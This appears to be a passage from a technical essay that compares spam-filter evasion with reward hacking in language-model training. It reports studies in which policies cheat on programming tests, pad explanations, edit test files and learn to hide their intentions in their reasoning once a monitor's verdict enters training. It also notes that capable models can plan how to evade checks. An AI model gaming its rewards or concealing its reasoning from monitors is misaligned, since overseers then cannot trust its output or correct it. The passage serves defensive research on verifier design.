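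Cheating is the quickest way to raise either mark, but the teacher can make studying the best choice by setting how much each mark counts. If both count equally and each hour adds the same number of points, an hour of study raises the grade by 2 and an hour of cheating by 1.5. If the test counts for more than two thirds of the grade, cheating on it raises the grade more than studying does. If cheating and copying each add 5 points an hour, no weighting makes studying the best choice, because 24 minutes of each, 48 minutes in total, bring the same marks as an hour of study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that whenever some rule that rewards higher marks can get students to study, a weighted sum of the marks can too.

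Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the difference between gaming and improvement. A classifier encourages improvement if people's responses to it raise their true quality on average, and otherwise it encourages gaming. Even a check on a mere symptom of quality can encourage improvement. In a version of their example with numbers filled in, a person gains z by raising the symptom by z, and pays

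cost = ½ × (1.25x² − xz + z²)

where x is the change in a cause of quality. The term −xz makes it cheaper to change both together. The best choice is z = 1.25 and x = 0.5, so quality rises by 0.5 although the classifier never measures it. If the term is +xz instead, the best choice lowers the cause, and quality falls by 0.5.

The same check can therefore help or harm, depending on costs. Miller and colleagues also prove that designing a classifier that encourages improvement is at least as hard as identifying which features cause quality. A list of words that good answers contain doesn't identify those causes.

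### What counts as a cost for a policy

A policy doesn't spend money or effort, but the penalty for moving away from the starting model works much like a cost. With a penalty of strength β, the earlier formula for the optimum gives an output with reward r(y) and starting probability π₀(y) a probability proportional to

exp([r(y) − c(y)] / β), with c(y) = β × log(1/π₀(y))

The policy therefore acts as if rarer outputs had a higher cost. With β at 0.1, the costs in the first example, 0.2 for fakes and 0.6 for real work, correspond to starting probabilities of 13.5% and 0.25%. If both receive a reward of 1, fakes outnumber real work by 55 to 1, as they did before training. Reducing the reward for fakes by 0.5 has the same effect as raising their cost to 0.7, and real work then outnumbers fakes by 2.7 to 1. Some fakes remain, whereas perfectly rational players would stop producing them.

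By this calculation, a developer can either lower the reward for fakes or start with a model that already does the real work more often. The penalty alone is not enough, because it penalizes a common fake less than a rare correct answer. The formula doesn't apply without a penalty, but rare outputs still take longer to become common.

### Eight defences compared

| Defence | Against spam or banned posts | With trained models | Does it carry over? |
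|---|---|---|---|
| Check what the reader sees | Rendering an email removes hidden words | Lean's kernel never receives comments | Yes, but visible padding remains |
| Charge for padding | Good words could no longer cancel spam-like words scored separately | A penalty for irrelevant features stopped padded explanations | Yes, if a program can tell what is irrelevant |
| Demand the same verdict after irrelevant changes | Deleting all spaces made one disguise useless | The renaming test exposed lists posing as rules | Yes |
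| Use evidence the writer doesn't control | Gmail scored the sender's past conduct | Models that could edit the test file learned to cheat | Yes, if the policy can't alter the evidence |
| Make a fake cost as much as the real thing | New card-payment accounts were slow and expensive to get | Only a valid proof should pass Lean | Yes, but few subjects allow it |
| Limit feedback | Blocking remote images hid which test emails arrived | Training uses every score | Only for a verifier kept out of training |
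| Keep the check secret | Spammers worked out AOL's secret system | Models learned a planted word that nobody had mentioned | Only for a verifier kept out of training |
| Update often | Retrained filters recovered until the words changed | Developers patched a proof checker and resumed training | Partly |

A reward program can easily copy the defence of checking only the displayed text, by deleting code comments, hidden formatting and anything else the user won't see before it scores the rest. But this doesn't stop visible padding, such as the nested "if" conditions from the phone agent that Froger and colleagues trained.

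A penalty for padding has to apply to irrelevant material rather than to length. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend adding a precision term to any reward that measures sufficiency or recall. If an explanation already cites the three features that matter, adding a fourth lowers its exact score from 1 to 0.86, and a fifth lowers it to 0.75. Their recall reward, which had no such penalty, reached 0.974 on cases from new rules although the true reward had fallen. In their second implementation, it did more damage than the sufficiency reward (0.122 against 0.083). The two rewards use different formulas but fail in the same way, which suggests that the missing penalty caused the failure.

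Requiring a reward function to give the same verdict after an irrelevant change to its input is the most promising of the low-effort defences. A rule against a known trick fails when the policy finds a variant. But if a program removes or scrambles the feature that the trick depends on, no variant of that feature earns reward, however many attempts the policy makes. The designer must know which changes are irrelevant, though. This is easy to judge for names in a logic puzzle, but changing a word in medical advice may alter its meaning. Froger and colleagues used the same idea to test their verifier, altering the reference actions in ways that should or should not affect the verdict and checking how the verifier responded.

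In training, evidence outside the writer's control can come from running a policy's code on tests that the policy can't edit. A policy has no domain name or past conduct to judge. The closest equivalent to a ruined reputation comes from the audit method of Moya and colleagues, where lowering the probability of one audited fake also lowers the probability of similar outputs. This can hurt good outputs too, just as blocking a shared domain hurts its honest senders. In one of their simulations, a simple penalty on audited fakes at first made correct answers rarer as well, but their full method avoided this.

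The strongest defence in theory is to make faking good work as hard as doing it, and formal proofs come closest to this. Elsewhere, designers may hope to get the same effect by combining checks. This works if real work passes all the checks together and each check takes substantial, separate effort to fake. It fails if the checks are easy to fake, because a policy can pass them by adding "Certainly", a heading and a closing phrase to the same answer.

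A similar remedy for spam filters, with the same limit, is to spread the weights evenly over many words so that a spammer must change more of them. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, measure a filter's security by the average number of words a spammer must change to get past it. A filter that uses fewer words may be just as accurate on ordinary mail but easier to evade. Spreading the weights may hinder a spammer with a short advertisement, but it probably only delays a policy, which can change every word of its answer.

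### Secrecy and the verifier that stays out of training

Hardt et al. and Kleinberg and Raghavan all reject secrecy as a reliable defence, because outsiders can work out the rule from its decisions. A policy receives those decisions directly as rewards. Replacing a detailed score with pass or fail doesn't hide much either, since spammers found good words using only yes-or-no answers.

Hiding a rule can leave the designer worse off than publishing it. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) prove that this can happen when people can't see the current classifier and respond to a weighted average of earlier ones. A policy is somewhat like these people, because its parameters reflect every version of the verifier it has trained on. After the verifier changes, the policy still has habits that earned reward under the old version.

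Secrecy works for a second verifier whose scores never enter training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Baker and colleagues' finding that a monitor reading a model's written reasoning detected more cheating on programming tasks than one that saw only its actions. When the monitor's verdict became part of the training, models could learn to hide their intentions in the reasoning and continue to cheat.

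Even a second verifier that stays out of the reward can leak a little information. If a developer saves 20 versions of a policy and releases the one that the second verifier scores highest, that choice is also optimization. But it carries at most about 4.3 bits (log₂ 20), while DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero used the rewards of millions of outputs. The danger grows if the developer also uses the second verifier to redesign the reward repeatedly. The developer should therefore run a few outputs through a third check that plays no part in these decisions.

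### Where evaders and policies differ

*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) points out that spammers have to balance evading filters against the original purpose of their email, whereas a policy in training has no such purpose to protect.

Spam filters also benefited from spammers who made little effort to evade them. Many kept using old software, and some had no reason to care about SpamAssassin. Reward functions don't get this benefit, because the training procedure scores every attempt and uses the score to update the policy, even when the possible gain is tiny. Weibo could tolerate posts that slipped past its filter because users feared later punishment, but such punishment affects a policy only if it is part of the training.

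In other ways the trainer is much better off than a mail provider:

- **The trainer sees every attempt.** A mail provider sees only the messages sent to its own users, and spammers can test their wording elsewhere. The record isn't enough to identify false accepts, but the trainer can pick any output from it and have someone examine it.
- **The trainer can stop.** Nobody can stop spammers from learning, but a policy changes only when the trainer runs an update. The trainer can repair the verifier while the policy stands still.
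- **The trainer can go back.** After the developers of LongCat-Flash-Prover found cheating, they returned to an earlier version of the model, which had not yet learned most of it. No mail provider can make spammers forget a trick.
- **The trainer can change the tasks.** Easier problems made cheating less rewarding in some experiments, and a different order delayed it. A filter has to accept whatever mail arrives.

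A reward function can also be stricter than a spam filter. If a spam filter often blocks legitimate mail, users will switch it off. If a reward function rejects a good answer, nobody loses a message, and the policy may produce another good answer on the next attempt. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore advise developers to choose a harsh verifier over a generous one if they must choose between them.

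That advice has exceptions. Arunkumar and colleagues cite an experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues on school mathematics in which random false rejects did more harm than random false accepts. Strictness is therefore most useful when a verifier's false accepts share a pattern that a policy could learn.

The resources needed for checking limit all these advantages. *No Free Checker* compares about 150 verifiers for robots and finds that the ones that give frequent verdicts using few resources tend to be less trustworthy. The trainer can hold back a better verifier, but can usually use it on only a small share of the outputs.

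### Does updating the verifier end the contest?

In simulations by Dalvi and colleagues, spammers and filters never reached a stable result, because words went out of use and then became effective again. Recent results with language models are more encouraging but still incomplete.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers can collect new judgements on the latest policy's answers, retrain the reward model on them and then train the policy again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated several such rounds, using a "gold-standard" reward model to stand in for the true reward. The gap between the learned and gold-standard rewards shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and the gap never disappeared. Starting each round from the original policy was the most robust approach, although it left less room for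 optimization. It was probably robust because restarting removed behaviour that earlier reward models had encouraged.

*Cooper* (2025) updates the policy and the reward model together during a single run. The reward model learns from examples that don't depend on its own output: answers that a rule-based checker accepts, which are nearly always correct. The paper reports that this method reduces reward hacking. A reward model trained on the paper's data still misjudged about one answer in ten on a standard test (89.42% accuracy).

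Another approach trains the reward model against a simple opponent before a policy can exploit it. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to give low scores to the answers an optimizer would choose. The opponent samples several responses from the starting model and selects among them. The paper explains that training a policy and a reward model against each other is harder because the reward keeps changing, which makes it difficult for training to converge.

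If a verifier learns only from the policy it judges, the two can also end up sharing mistakes. Wang, Tian and colleagues warn in their survey that such pairs may settle on a shortcut that both treat as good work. They cite an experiment in which a model's self-generated rewards often failed to produce a reliable judge without human preference data. An update therefore helps most when it adds information from outside the loop, such as audits, human judgements or a precise rule.

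Even good information may leave some cheating. Moya and colleagues prove an upper limit for their audit method. If q(t) is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong after training for time t, then

q(t) ≤ e^(−at) × q(0) + (D / 4a) × (1 − e^(−at))

Here, a measures how strongly the audits correct the policy, and D is the largest pressure towards false accepts during training. With q(0) at 30%, a at 1 and D at 0.2, the limit falls to about 6% by t = 3 and then approaches 5%. If a doubles, that final value halves, but it reaches zero only if D is zero. The actual share may be below the limit, but the proof assumes that the audits cover every kind of false accept the policy produces, which few developers could guarantee.

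Frequent updates are also unnecessary if an old verifier still ranks outputs correctly. In one of Arunkumar and colleagues' experiments, the verifier lacked a rule and so was wrong in about 10% of all possible cases. The policies trained on it still did about as well as those trained on the exact reward. A developer should therefore update a verifier when outside checks show that it has begun to score worse outputs above better ones, whatever its age.

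Updating a reward function does not by itself end cheating, though it often reduces it. An update can end a particular trick if it removes the feature the trick depends on, as the renaming test does. If it only adds a rule against the latest wording, a new wording can still get through.

### Does it matter that spammers have intentions?

One objection to this comparison is that spammers know a filter exists, want to beat it and can plan how, while small models trained by reinforcement learning probably do none of this. Spam might therefore be a poor guide to how these models behave.

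The main argument doesn't require intentions, however. In the game of Hardt and colleagues, the Contestant picks the change that maximizes reward minus cost. Any process that repeatedly favours high-scoring outputs leads to similar changes, even if nobody understands the verifier. Prime Intellect's models learned to write "silver" without any information about the hidden reward. Some changes in spam may have arisen the same way, if senders whose messages happened to get through stayed in business and the others gave up.

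An evader's intentions affect which tricks it can find. A spammer who reads SpamAssassin's rules can write a new disguise, but a simple policy has to produce a trick by accident before training can reinforce it. Some planted features were apparently too rare for this to happen. The spam comparison can therefore make a small model look more dangerous than it is.

The difference between spammers and models shrinks as models improve. Wang, Tian and colleagues note that large models can reason about how they are being evaluated, which lets them look for a weakness on purpose. During training, such a model can plan how to evade a check, as a spammer does, and it also gets a score for every attempt.
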